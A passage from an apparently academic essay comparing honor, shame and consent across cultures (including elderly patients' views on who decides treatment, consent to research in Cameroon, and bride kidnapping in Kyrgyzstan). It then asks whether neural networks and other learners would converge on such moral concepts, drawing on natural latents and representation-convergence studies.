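Fourteen societies in three parts of the world are too few to show how common each logic is worldwide. A much larger project, *PSA-JTF2*, may help. It is run by the Psychological Science Accelerator, an international network of laboratories, and released a preprint in 2024. The project is developing a measure of dignity, honor and face and plans to publish a score for each country. The scores will help show where each logic is common, but a single honor score could hide the differences between parts of honor that Vignoles and colleagues found.

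### Whether the parts belong together

Honor may have no common core, and researchers may group unrelated concerns because English has one word for them. The survey results partly support this view. East Asian students worried a great deal about family reputation and sexual propriety but did not think honor values were especially common in their societies. Even in responses to the general statements about honor, people within a society who wanted to defend their family's reputation did not necessarily favour showing off and retaliating. Societies' averages did vary along one dimension, but this may reflect how societies differ rather than how individuals group these concerns.

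However, the ethnographies show that some communities connect the parts of honor, and have a reason to. In Sicily, according to Pitt-Rivers, people distinguished a family's "name", which depended on its origins and the reputation of its men, from its "blood", which depended on the sexual purity of its women. Both belonged to one family honor, which women urged their men to fight for, so a man who defended his sister's reputation was also defending the honor of his family.

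Alternatively, honor may be a local form of a universal concern for reputation. Pitt-Rivers thought honor was universal in some such sense. In his example, a clumsy passenger on a bus trampled a London barrow-boy's foot. The boy said nothing, but kicked the man's shins as he got off. Concern for reputation probably is universal, since people everywhere depend on others who can choose whether to trust them. But it also leads people to pay their bills on time, so it is broader than honor, and it does not explain why an aristocrat had to fight over an insult that nobody else heard.

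Stewart's right to respect is a better candidate for a culture-specific concept, if "culture-specific" can include concepts found in more than one culture. The Sinai Bedouin and European nobles both had it, but modern Western countries mostly do not organize respect this way. Many of their laws give every adult a right to respect that cowardice or a broken promise cannot take away. A modern American may still despise a coward, but this does not entitle anyone to stop treating the coward as an equal.

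The evidence best fits the view that the parts of honor vary within limits and that local concepts combine them in particular ways. People in distant societies recognize concerns about insult, family reputation, sexual modesty and integrity, but weigh them differently. *Vergüenza*, *'ard* and *hasham* each connect some of these concerns for a reason that an outsider has to learn. *Qeirat* may be another such concept, an Iranian way of combining concerns that Americans also have. A questionnaire that measures each part separately would miss these connections.

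### Words for shame and guilt

If the parts of honor are widespread but combined differently from place to place, languages should have words for the feelings involved but divide those feelings differently. Shame is the most relevant of these feelings, because people are supposed to feel it when they lose honor. The anthropologist Ruth Benedict contrasted shame, which she thought arises from violating a community's values, with guilt, which arises from violating one's own. Other scholars later sorted whole societies into "shame cultures" and "guilt cultures".

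Jaffe, Flórez and colleagues (2014), in *On the biological and cultural evolution of shame*, used Google Translate to look up words for shame, guilt, embarrassment, pain and fear in 64 languages. Every language had at least one word for shame and one for guilt, and no word covered both. In 14 languages, including Arabic, Spanish and Turkish, a single word could mean either shame or embarrassment. Most languages had more words for shame than for guilt, but English had more for guilt.

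The word counts don't reliably show what a culture values. The program found one word for guilt and three for shame in Czech, but five and nine in Slovak, a closely related language. It also started from English words, so it was bound to find translations for an English distinction. It found no overlap between shame and guilt in Chinese, but a detailed study of Chinese shame words, cited by Jaffe and colleagues, found that guilt was one of the meanings within shame.

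Their interviews with 16 Sanema people in Venezuela are more informative because the interviewers asked when people would use a particular word. The Sanema word closest to "shame" is *kili*. People said they would feel *kili* if they were caught stealing, if others found out they had hit their wife, or if everyone looked at their underwear. They would also feel it if a jungle cat appeared in the forest, if a doctor gave them an injection, or if their daughter was about to die. The word therefore covers what English speakers would call shame, embarrassment, fear and perhaps grief.

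As with *bu daode*, a broad word does not prove that its speakers have only one concept. The Sanema probably distinguish facing a jungle cat from facing their neighbours after a theft. But like *kili*, the other words for shame discussed here cover more than the English one. *Hasham* includes deference that brings a young man credit, and *vergüenza* can mean either a person's honor or the humiliation of losing it. A researcher who asks about "shame" in all these places may be asking about a shared reaction, but the translated word will bring different situations to mind.

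## Consent: who may permit what, and on whose behalf

A surgeon may cut into a patient's abdomen if the patient has agreed to the operation, but commits a serious assault if the patient has refused it. Consent, in this minimal sense, is permission that makes an otherwise wrongful act allowable. People who borrow tools, enter one another's houses and marry have uses for this idea, so it is plausibly part of a universal core. Communities that share it can still disagree on four points.

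Cultures can differ about consent on four points. The first is who has standing to give permission, for example whether the patient or her eldest son should agree to an operation. The second is what counts as giving it, which might be a signature, a nod or silence. The third is what invalidates it. Almost everyone would say that permission given at knifepoint is invalid, but there is less agreement about permission obtained by a lie or given for fear of disgrace. Finally, cultures may differ over which acts need permission at all. A doctor who must ask a patient before operating may feel free to tell her children what he found. Two cultures could agree on three of these points and differ on the fourth, so saying that they have "different concepts of consent" conveys little without specifying where they differ.

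### Who decides for a dying patient

American medical ethics has held since about 1970 that patients have the right to make their own decisions. In *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy*, Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues (1995) surveyed 800 people aged 65 or over at 31 senior centres in Los Angeles County, 200 from each of four ethnic groups, to find out how widely they shared this view. Interviewers described a patient with incurable cancer and asked what the doctor should tell the patient. They then said the patient had become very ill, and asked who should mainly decide whether to use machines that would briefly prolong life.

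| Group | Tell the patient it is cancer | Tell the patient death is likely | Patient decides | Family decides | Doctor or someone else decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European American | 87% | 69% | 65% | 21% | 15% |
| African American | 89% | 63% | 60% | 26% | 15% |
| Mexican American | 65% | 48% | 41% | 46% | 14% |
| Korean American | 47% | 35% | 28% | 57% | 16% |

At least 90% of every group thought the doctor should tell the family. Ethnicity predicted answers better than age, religion, income or schooling did, but no group was unanimous. More than a quarter of Korean Americans wanted the patient to decide, and about a third of European Americans did not. The question also left open whether the patient could think and speak. Someone who pictured an unconscious patient might choose the family without doubting that a conscious patient is entitled to decide.

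Mexican Americans who used more English and mixed more with English speakers were more willing to tell a patient about the cancer (83%, against 60% of the others), but no more likely to let the patient decide about the machines (36% against 42%, a difference that could easily be chance). The evidence is weak, since the more assimilated group had only about 40 people, but it suggests that people's views on what a patient should know may change without affecting their views on who should decide.

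*A Discourse of Relationships in Bioethics* (Frank, Blackhall and colleagues, 1998) describes a long interview with Hye-ran Kim, a 79-year-old immigrant from Seoul whose survey answers were typical of the Korean American participants. Seven years earlier, a doctor had scheduled an operation for her. When her symptoms stopped, she told her children she no longer needed it, but they told her to follow the doctor's instructions, and she did. Two years after the operation, they told her that she had had cancer. By the standards of American medicine, she could not have given informed consent, because nobody had told her what the operation was for. Mrs. Kim thought her children had done a good thing, because she believed that patients who know they have cancer cannot stop thinking about death.

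She also said she would ask for life support to keep her husband or a child alive even one more day, though she herself would rather die sooner than suffer. If her children wanted life support for her, they might ask for it. She was the one dying, she said, "so I don't control the situation." Frank and colleagues connect her view with family duties, including *hyodo*, the Korean counterpart of *xiao*.

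It is not clear whose permission makes the treatment acceptable in Mrs. Kim's view. Her children may be using authority she has handed to them, or they may have authority of their own because it is their duty to keep her alive. An interviewer could distinguish these possibilities by asking whether her children would wrong her if she clearly refused the machines and they had a doctor connect them anyway. If she said yes, her refusal would still have authority, even though she normally leaves decisions to them. Her remark about control suggests that she might say no.

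These answers are more than thirty years old, and such attitudes can change fast. Blackhall and colleagues cite a 1961 survey in which 90% of American doctors did not tell patients they had cancer. When researchers repeated the survey in 1979, 97% had a policy of telling them. South Korea has also changed its rules. Since 2018, adults there have been able to record in advance that they do not want life-prolonging treatment, and the law lets relatives decide together when nobody knows what the patient wanted. The 1995 figures are good evidence that elderly people in one city disagreed about standing, but a poor guide to what Korean Americans or Mexican Americans think now.

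### The chief's permission and the villager's

Medical researchers must normally obtain informed consent from each participant, after explaining the purpose of the study and its risks. In parts of Africa, people also expect them to ask someone else. For *Perceptions of consent, permission structures and approaches to the community* (2014), Kengne-Ouafo, Nji and colleagues interviewed 179 people in North West Cameroon before a genetic study of podoconiosis, a disease that causes swollen legs in people who farm barefoot on volcanic soil. Participants said that researchers should approach the *fon*, the traditional ruler, and then the heads of the village quarters and of each family. Several men thought the family head should give consent because he would be held responsible if anything went wrong. Most of the women who discussed the question agreed.

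But some women said that a family head could be wrong and might change his mind if they argued with him, and one said that a person could decide for herself if his decision was unsatisfactory. Men and women under 25 generally said the decision was theirs. One young man said he was old enough to know what was good for him. The study may understate this dissent, because 58 of the 72 individual interviews were with men, who have a stake in who decides for their households.

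Even where everyone wants the *fon* involved, his approval need not amount to consent on anyone's behalf. A health worker explained that when researchers go to the *fon* and his council, people know that the study is something good. His approval then serves as a recommendation. It may also allow researchers to work in the village, but taking a villager's blood is a separate act that may need permission from someone else.

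*Balancing Ethics and Culture* (Appiah, Raviola and Weobong, 2024), a review of 35 papers on informed consent in Africa, describes a Kenyan study in which the chief's permission was necessary but not sufficient. People widely agreed that chiefs and elders could approve research in the community, but that households and individuals should still make their own decisions.

Researchers have to ask what happens when a leader and an individual disagree to find out whether the leader's permission replaces the individual's. A father has a veto if his refusal keeps a willing daughter out of the study. He has the authority to consent in her place only if his agreement commits her even when she refuses. The Cameroonian women who said that the father should authorize participation did not say whether he could enrol someone against her will.

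Of the 35 papers that Appiah and colleagues reviewed, 27 argue that the individual model of consent conflicts with African social values. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because 14 of the 35 were commentaries, perspectives or narrative reviews. The findings from surveys and interviews are more mixed. In one Nigerian study, 78% of research participants had discussed the decision with someone else, but people can take advice and still decide for themselves. Asking permission is a better sign that someone else has standing to allow or refuse participation. In the same study, 39% of participants had asked a spouse or relative for permission, and half of all the women had asked their husbands before enrolling.

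Communities within one country can also differ. In Botswana, carers in the capital, Gaborone, decided for themselves whether to take part in a study, while participants from the village of Letlhakeng wanted the researchers to ask the community leader first. Among the Yoruba of western Nigeria, men said they were protecting women by deciding for them, but the women saw this as a limit on their autonomy. A study in Malawi warned that authoritarian leaders could pressure people into taking part. An outsider who treats the chief's or the husband's opinion as the view of the whole culture is taking a side in these disputes.

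What counts as giving consent also varies. An American hospital wants a signature because it is hard to dispute later, but Ethiopian participants in one study preferred to agree aloud because they associated signing with legal liability. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, research assistants reported that many participants were willing to give permission but disliked signing because they feared that the form would commit them to something unknown.

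An unfamiliar word can cause a similar misunderstanding. *Preferences for onward health data use in the electronic age* (LeFevre, Welte and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 62 maternity patients and 12 health workers in South Africa. Some patients confused the English word "consent" with "concerned". They better understood the equivalents in their own languages: *imvume* in isiXhosa and isiZulu, *tetla* in Setswana and *tumellano* in Sesotho. The paper does not report how many people understood each word, but its finding is a reason not to infer that people lack a concept because they don't understand the English term for it.

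The South African interviews also raise the question of which acts need consent. Health workers associated consent with physical examinations and procedures such as HIV tests, and did not formally ask patients for permission to reuse their medical records. Most patients did not know that anyone used their data for anything beyond their own treatment, so their failure to object is no evidence that they would consider permission unnecessary.

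### Abduction and elopement in Central Asia

Marriage by abduction in Kyrgyzstan and Kazakhstan looks like a counterexample to any universal concept of consent, but its Kyrgyz name, *ala kachuu*, is also used for elopements that both partners have planned. *Bride kidnapping in Northern Kyrgyzstan as the initial stage of subjectivity-forming process* (Pietrowiak 2020) translates the full phrase as "capture the girl and escape" and reports that *ala* can suggest a lack of consent or a trick.

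Couples have had good reasons to stage a kidnapping. *Bride Kidnapping in the Kyrgyz Republic* (Amsler and Kleinbach, 1999) notes that it can take the choice of partner away from parents who would otherwise arrange the marriage. According to the Wilson Center's *The Rise of Non-Consensual Bride Kidnapping in Kazakhstan*, by the 1970s most kidnap marriages there were elopements of this kind. Soviet law banned forced marriage, while Kazakh custom discouraged girls from openly pursuing a husband, so a staged abduction let a woman choose without appearing to. In earlier times, men had often kidnapped a bride because her father refused or because their own family could not afford the bridewealth, so these marriages lacked the father's permission, whether or not the woman wanted them.

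In a forced abduction, a man and his friends seize a woman or trick her into a car and take her to his family's house. His female relatives lead her behind a curtain, comfort her, tell her how they were kidnapped themselves and try to put a scarf on her head. Wearing the scarf signals that she accepts the marriage. They may also ask her to write to her parents saying that she wants to stay. If she tries to leave, an old woman may stand or lie across the threshold. Stepping over an elder would be gravely disrespectful, and the groom's family would curse the abducted woman for it.

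Shame makes leaving even harder. Once a woman has spent a night in the house, people may assume that she has had sex there, and her own parents may urge her to stay to protect the family's honor. Pietrowiak describes a woman who left in the morning without having had sex with the man. At 37 she was unmarried and living with her mother, while he had married another woman he had kidnapped. A bride who finally leaves the scarf on may therefore be choosing the less bad of two outcomes she did not want.

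Men and women often disagree about whether a bride consented. Amsler and Kleinbach collected 225 questionnaires, mostly from students, each about one kidnapping the respondent knew of. Forty-four percent of the men said the woman had agreed to it, compared with 14% of the women. The sample was not random, and men and women may have chosen different cases to report.

In *Discrepancies in Self-reporting of Bride Kidnapping in Kyrgyzstan*, Halimbekh, Campbell and colleagues (2025) questioned husbands and wives about the same marriages. Their sample of 468 people in two villages included 171 couples. Overall, 46% of women and 31% of men described their marriage as a kidnapping without consent. When spouses disagreed, the husband usually described the marriage as more consensual than the wife did.

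Husbands may be hiding a crime by calling these marriages consensual, since abduction for marriage now carries five to seven years in prison. Or they may sincerely count a scarf and a letter as consent, while their wives think force and fear cancelled it. Halimbekh and colleagues favour the second explanation, partly because fathers described their sons' marriages as more consensual than the sons did. If men were only trying to look respectable, the sons should have been at least as evasive. Husbands and wives also agreed more often about recent marriages, but forced kidnappings had become much rarer by then, which left less to disagree about. The estimated probability that a woman would report a forced kidnapping fell from 63% for marriages of the 1990s to 9% for those after 2010.

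### Why an overridden refusal is still a refusal

The details of bride kidnapping suggest that people who carry off a crying woman have a concept of refusal. The groom's relatives spend hours trying to obtain her agreement, which they would have no reason to do if it meant nothing. The Wilson Center reports that most men who kidnap women against their will do so because they know the women would otherwise say no.

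Some refusals succeed. One of Amsler and Kleinbach's respondents described a student whose former boyfriend lured her into a taxi that gradually filled with his friends. They drove her for four hours to another town. She refused to write the letter, refused the scarf several times and kept saying that her parents would decide. Her brother came the next day and, after long negotiations, took her home. She deferred to her parents partly out of respect for them and partly to gain time, so she may have both accepted their right to decide and used it to resist her kidnappers.

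However, convention can make a refusal hard to recognize. Pietrowiak explains that people expect a kidnapped woman to cry even in a mock kidnapping, so bystanders ignore her screams. One of Amsler and Kleinbach's respondents likewise wrote that some women who want to marry the man pretend to resist because it would be embarrassing not to. So although the community has the concept of refusal, a woman kidnapped against her will has no way of refusing that a passer-by would believe.

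Many local people object to bride kidnapping on grounds of consent. One respondent disapproved of it because it "doesn't take a woman's consent into account." Respondents thought that only 7% of the kidnapped women's mothers and 4% of the fathers had wanted the abduction. When Kleinbach discussed the practice with his students in the Kyrgyz city of Osh, the women were outspoken and only a few men defended it as a tradition. The Wilson Center found that very few Kazakhs supported kidnapping a woman against her will. New Lines Institute's *A Bride to Take* adds that imams and Islamic scholars forbid the practice, and that Islamic law requires the uncoerced consent of both partners.

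Some people still defend or excuse bride kidnapping. Werner, Edling and colleagues (2018) note in *Bride kidnapping in post-Soviet Eurasia* that some local people call it a cultural tradition while others question it, especially when the woman is unwilling. Village councils of elders often do not take it seriously, according to Halimbekh and colleagues. The Kyrgyz authorities dismissed 460 of the 560 cases they registered in 2021. Many victims never go to the police, as The Times of Central Asia reports in *Bride Kidnapping in Central Asia* (2026). These facts are evidence that some people give little weight to a woman's refusal and consider her acceptance valid even under heavy pressure, but not that anyone fails to tell an elopement from an abduction.

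### Lies and incapacity in American judgments

Americans disagree with experts about what invalidates consent. Suppose a woman who would never knowingly sleep with a married man sleeps with one who tells her he is single. Many philosophers would say that the lie invalidates her consent, because she would have refused if she had known the truth. In a series of experiments published as *Commonsense Consent* (2020), the legal scholar Roseanna Sommers found that most people thought deceived persons had consented, in more than two dozen stories about sex, surgery, medical research, police searches and contracts.

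People may still deny that the student in the taxi case consented to marriage, since she agreed only to a ride to her university. Lawyers have long distinguished a lie about what a person is agreeing to from a lie about a reason for agreeing, and only the second resembles the case of the supposedly single man. People who call a deceived person's agreement "consent" also need not excuse the liar, who may have wronged her in some other way.

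In a 2022 article, Joanna Demaree-Cotton and Sommers used stories about sex, medicine and police entry into a home to study what kind of decision people require for valid consent. Participants were less likely to consider consent valid if the person in the story lacked the capacity to make an autonomous decision. If the person had that capacity, it made little difference whether they used it. By this standard, a patient who agreed to an operation on a whim would still give valid consent, as long as they weren't too sedated to understand the risks.

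Both projects used American participants and stories in English, so they cannot show whether people in Bishkek or Bamenda treat lies and incapacity as those participants did. Neither project tested the kind of pressure that the threshold and the scarf create. Researchers could translate the stories and add one in which a woman agrees to marry only because leaving would disgrace her parents. They could also vary who gives permission, since stories about an individual patient or householder don't test who has the standing to give it.

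Even without such a test, the American results matter for the comparison. Informed consent, as hospitals and ethics committees define it, requires people to know the relevant facts, and ordinary Americans apparently use a less demanding concept. A study that contrasts African villagers' opinions with an American consent form therefore compares laypeople in one place with professionals in another. Some of the difference it finds may be between laypeople and experts, and that part would also appear within the United States.

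### Whether a minimum remains

The anthropologist Kirsten Bell has argued that informed consent is hard to transfer even between academic disciplines. In *Resisting Commensurability* (2014), she opposes treating it as a virtue of anthropological fieldwork. Informed consent suits a clinical trial, where a researcher can describe a procedure beforehand and a participant can accept or decline it at a definite moment. An anthropologist who lives in a village for a year cannot say in advance what she will learn, and a conversation over dinner may turn out to be data.

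Her argument concerns fieldwork, but the evidence from medicine and Africa parallels each of her points. Using a consent form means assuming that one individual has the standing to agree, that people agree by signing, that missing information invalidates the agreement, and that everyone can tell where the act begins and ends. Mrs. Kim would reject the information requirement, and the Ethiopian participants disliked the signature. If consent means what the form requires, then the concept is local and fairly recent, even in the United States.

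The best reply is that the form is only one way of specifying the four points, and that the minimal idea doesn't depend on it. Kenyan villagers, young Cameroonians and Kyrgyz critics of abduction all treat a person's own refusal as a reason against doing something to her, even where they also give a chief or a parent a say. This fits constrained variation, with the four points as what varies. There is much less evidence for a stronger minimum, in which nobody else's permission can outweigh a competent adult's refusal. Few of these studies included questions about what should happen when the two conflict, and Mrs. Kim's answers suggest that some people would side with the family.

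Blackhall and colleagues propose a practical version of the minimum. Doctors should ask patients whether they want to hear about their illness and make the decisions, or would rather leave both to their families, and should respect either answer. They think forcing information and choices on someone who wants neither would be a new form of "doctor knows best". Their proposal makes the family's authority depend on the patient's permission, so it is not neutral on whether families have standing of their own. The question can also give away the secret, since a patient who is asked after a scan will guess that the news is bad. Doctors could reduce that risk by asking all patients when they first register, before there is a diagnosis to hide.

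## What different learners would converge on under each hypothesis

The young Cameroonians and the Kyrgyz critics of abduction who treat a person's refusal as a reason grew up far apart, but they have the same kind of body and have always depended on other people. An artificial learning system has no such body or upbringing, though it may learn from a great deal of text by people who have both. If these systems form moral concepts, they might all form the same ones, or each might form those of the communities that supplied its data. Which is more likely depends partly on which hypothesis about human cultures is true and partly on how learners in general form concepts.

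According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, associated with John Wentworth, many different learners will form the same concepts because those concepts efficiently summarize structure in the world. Knowing that something is a tree lets a learner predict roots, bark and a need for water, so the category is useful to almost any creature that deals with plants. It is less obvious what "cruel" or *xiao* (filial piety) would summarize for a learner that cannot be hurt and has no parents.

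### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give a mathematical condition under which one learner can be sure of translating a concept into another learner's terms. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent variables. A latent variable is something nobody observes directly, such as a disease that explains two symptoms. Alice wants to know that her latent variable, Λ, can be worked out from Bob's, whichever one he uses. She can be sure of this only if Λ meets two conditions, called mediation and redundancy:

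$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

Mediation means that once Alice knows Λ, she can learn nothing more about either observation from the other. Redundancy means that each observation alone is enough to determine Λ. The temperature of a gas in a sealed container comes close to meeting both conditions. Alice can measure it in either of two distant corners, and once she knows it, she can learn nothing about the exact motions of the molecules in one corner from those in the other. Wentworth and Lorell call such a variable a natural latent.

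Bob has to explain every connection between the two observations, so his latent variable must also mediate between them. Any information they share therefore passes through his variable. Each observation determines Alice's Λ, so Λ is part of that shared information, and Bob's variable determines it too. The conditions are also necessary. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his variable, so Alice has no guarantee that his variable determines Λ unless Λ can be recovered from each observation alone.

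Real concepts meet the conditions only approximately, but Wentworth and Lorell show that the theorem tolerates small errors. In their example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and notes the median of each batch, that is, whether heads or tails came up more often. After seeing the second batch, she has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median, where 1 bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. By the theorem, anyone who knows the coin's bias can then predict the median with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

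People sometimes define redundancy more loosely, as surviving the loss of any one observation. For example, any 999 of 1,000 rolls of a loaded die give almost the same estimate of its bias, although a single roll is very little evidence of it. The loose and strict definitions are equivalent for two observations but can differ for three or more, which matters when the observations are cultures.

The theorem does not require Alice and Bob to share any values. An Ohioan and a Confucian could predict equally well what the neighbours in each town will say about the care home and still disagree about the son. But natural latents do not always exist, and the theorem does not show that learners will use them when they do. Wentworth and Lorell expect that learners often will. Their intuition is that a system with limited capacity benefits from the smallest variable that connects its observations,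 and that a system that cannot trust any single input benefits from tracking what all its inputs reveal. Experiments are still needed to test whether learners converge.

### Neural networks and their neighbours

The best-known claim that different learners converge is in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that neural networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name alludes to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows on the wall. In the analogy, images and texts are the shadows, and the networks supposedly recover the reality that produces them.

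A network represents each input as a list of numbers, or a point in a space where similar inputs lie close together. Huh and colleagues gave pictures to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models, then compared which items were neighbours in each space. If three of a picture's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model have captions among the ten nearest to its own caption in a language model, the overlap for that picture is 0.3. More capable language models had a higher average overlap with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1. With about a thousand pictures, that is roughly sixteen times what chance would produce for one pair of layers, though most neighbours were still not shared.

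Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect different networks to converge on similar representations. The more tasks a network must do, the fewer representations work well for all of them. Larger networks are also more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend towards simple solutions. They prove convergence only for certain learners in an idealized world, where every kind of observation preserves all the information about an event. Real pictures and sentences lose some of that information. They mention that no image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and a photograph can show a surgeon cutting into a patient but not whether the patient agreed to it. Agreement between vision and language models would therefore be better evidence that injury is a natural category than that consent or honor is.

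Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some of the reported convergence was an artifact of network size. Measures that compare all the distances in two spaces give higher scores to networks with longer lists of numbers, even if the networks have nothing in common. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks get more chances at a high score.

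To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, repeated the analysis many times and treated a high score from the shuffled data as the new zero. If the real score is 0.40 and the threshold from shuffling is 0.25, the corrected score is (0.40 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.20. The correction lowered the correlation between one common global measure and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between neighbour overlap and capability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on which items are close to which, but they found little evidence of convergence on the distances between them.

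In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that correcting the best match over all layers can remove a real trend. In one family of language models, the correction turned a trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend in the global measure with language-model size kept its direction, so they consider global convergence an open question. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that newer models still follow the original trend if the captions are clean and informative, although vision and language models remain much less alike than two models of the same type.

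*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) finds that vision and language models match each other on broad classes almost as well as two models of the same type do, but less well on the finer order within a class. This may be the most relevant finding for moral concepts, because cultures seem to differ in a similar way. Hardly anyone would confuse a poisoning with a harmless meal, but people in Yasawa and Los Angeles disagree about whether an accidental poisoning is as bad as a deliberate one. Even strong convergence on broad classes would not settle such questions.

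### From human agreement to machine convergence

If some moral category occurs in every culture, one could argue that machines will form it too. On this argument, unrelated societies arrived at the category independently, and neither shared biology nor common descent would account for their agreement. The best explanation is that the structure of social life makes the category useful. Any learner that deals with people gains by tracking that structure, so it will form the category.

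Cultures may share a category because they inherited or borrowed it (Galton's problem), so the claim that they developed it independently has to be defended for each category. The pledge of honor Stewart describes, which Bedouin and European nobles seem to have invented separately, is a rare case with detailed evidence. History can also shape a category that is useful. *The role of history in how efficient color names evolve* (2024), a report on a study by Colin Twomey and colleagues, attributes colour categories to a combination of communicative needs, efficiency and historical constraints.

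Shared biology is harder to rule out, because all human societies have it in common. People everywhere may condemn injury because social life would collapse otherwise, or because they all have nerves that make injury painful. Neural networks raise a similar doubt. In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) accept that networks trained separately on text, images and sound share a common structure, but they deny that this structure must belong to a fundamental level of reality. It might come from the training methods, how human brains process information, or the environments people live in on Earth. People took the photographs and wrote the captions in the training data, so both record what people notice.

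For a learner trained on human data, the prediction is the same whether biology or social structure explains the agreement across cultures. Even if disgust at incest were entirely innate, a language model would predict human writing better by representing which acts people find disgusting. The explanation does matter for a learner that has never had human data, but researchers have hardly any evidence about what moral concepts such a learner would form. The argument for convergence is therefore most plausible for systems trained on human writing, but their convergence would be the weakest evidence about whether a category is useful apart from human biology.

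Whether tracking a structure helps a learner also depends on the learner's task. Huh and colleagues limit their argument to systems that perform well on many tasks. A program that steers a car must predict what will injure a pedestrian, but it doesn't need to predict what would disgrace the pedestrian's family.

Even a learner that tracks the structure may not form the category. In the hawk-dove game, a learner could predict perfectly who will fight over a fruit tree by representing the payoffs and the local rule, without a general concept of theft. It is also hard to tell from the outside which category a learner has formed. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) applies a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If a horse seen in bad light sets off the same internal state as a dog, the state might represent dogs, with an occasional error, or it might represent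 both dogs and badly lit horses. Similarity between two networks does not settle this, because both might have the same ambiguous state. A state that responds to stabbings and beatings could represent injury or whatever English speakers condemn.

A learner can represent the human category without acting on it, just as a historian can master the rules of duelling without fighting duels.

### Eight acts and two communities

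A learner's conclusions depend heavily on what it observes. Suppose there are eight equally common acts, one for each combination of three features: whether the act injures someone, overrides a person's will or lowers the family's standing. Communities A and B both condemn acts that injure someone, but A also condemns acts that override a person's will, while B also condemns acts that lower the family's standing.

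| Act | Injures | Overrides will | Lowers standing | A condemns | B condemns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man beats his sister in the market square | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A masked robber breaks a stranger's arm | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Two cousins agree to a fistfight at a wedding | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two friends agree to a secret duel and one is wounded | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
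| A man publishes his sister's love letters against her wishes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A nurse slips a harmless vitamin to a patient who refused it | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A daughter happily marries a man her relatives despise | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| A woman repaints her own door | No | No | No | No | No |

The communities agree about six of the eight acts, but only injury matters to both. Injury exactly meets the mediation condition for a natural latent behind their verdicts, but it fails the redundancy condition. It meets the first because both communities condemn every injurious act, and among the other four, A's verdict depends on the person's will and B's on the family's standing, which vary independently. But A condemns six acts, of which four injure someone, so a learner who hears that A condemns an act can't be sure that it injured anyone. On average, hearing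 A's verdict reduces the learner's uncertainty about injury from 1 bit to 0.69 bits.

The result changes if each observation is a community's whole list of verdicts. A learner can infer from A's list that injury and the person's will both matter there, and from B's list that injury and the family's standing matter. Either list alone is enough to discover that people condemn injury, but a learner can find the rule about the person's will only in A's list and the rule about the family's standing only in B's. In this sense a rule against injury is the shared core, although someone who had studied only A could not tell which of its two rules was shared.

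A third community, C, condemns an act if it overrides a person's will or lowers the family's standing. Each of the three features now matters to two of the three communities. All three features pass the loose version of redundancy, since dropping any one community leaves at least one other that cares about each feature. None passes the strict version, because no feature can be recovered from each community on its own. A researcher who tests for universals by removing one culture at a time could therefore conclude that all three features are universal when none is.

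The example also shows that a learner might not form the category of injury even when both communities share it. A learner that only has to predict the verdicts of A and B can group the first five acts as "condemned by both", which puts the love letters with the beatings. It needs a separate category for injury only if it must also predict something else, such as who will see a doctor or what a third community will condemn.

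### Colour names near the best trade-off

In the toy case, a community either cares about a feature or ignores it. Under constrained variation, communities can also put boundaries in different places, and colour naming is the best-studied example. English has separate words for green and blue, while many languages use one word for both. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, analysed how speakers of 110 languages from nonindustrialized societies, as well as English speakers, named 330 coloured chips. A language with a single colour word would be very simple but useless for picking out a chip, and one with 330 words would be precise but hard to learn. Zaslavsky and colleagues suggest that languages balance the two by minimizing

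$$F_\beta = I(M;W) - \beta\, I(W;U)$$

where M is the colour the speaker has in mind, W is the word and U is the actual colour. The first term measures the complexity of the vocabulary, in bits. It is 0 for a single word and 1 for two words that divide equally common chips in half, and about 8.4 if every chip has its own name. The second term measures accuracy, or how much the word tells a listener about the colour, and β is how much accuracy is worth. For each value of β there is a best possible vocabulary.

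All the languages came close to the best possible trade-off, with β only slightly above 1. To check that the test was not too easy, Zaslavsky and colleagues created 39 artificial variants of each language by shifting its categories around the range of hues. In 93% of cases, the real language did better than all of its variants. Changes in β alone also accounted for much of the difference between languages.

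Other studies suggest that this is not just a coincidence of present-day vocabularies. *The evolution of color naming reflects pressure for efficiency* reports that colour naming in Nafaanra, a language of Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire, changed over four decades but stayed close to the optimum, which random drift would probably not do. Among the Hadza, the average person could name only about half of 23 coloured tiles, and people often used different words for the same tile. Yet *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* found that 74% of the groups of tiles that a person called by one name fell entirely within a single category known from other languages.

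Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (*Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, 2021) trained pairs of neural networks to play a game in which one sends a word and the other uses it to choose between two colours. The networks invented vocabularies about as efficient and complex as human ones, but not when they could exchange continuous signals instead of separate words. This limits what the result implies about concepts, since a network's internal representations are also continuous. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (*Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, 2023) found that networks developed human-like systems most clearly when they both communicated and passed their language on to new learners.

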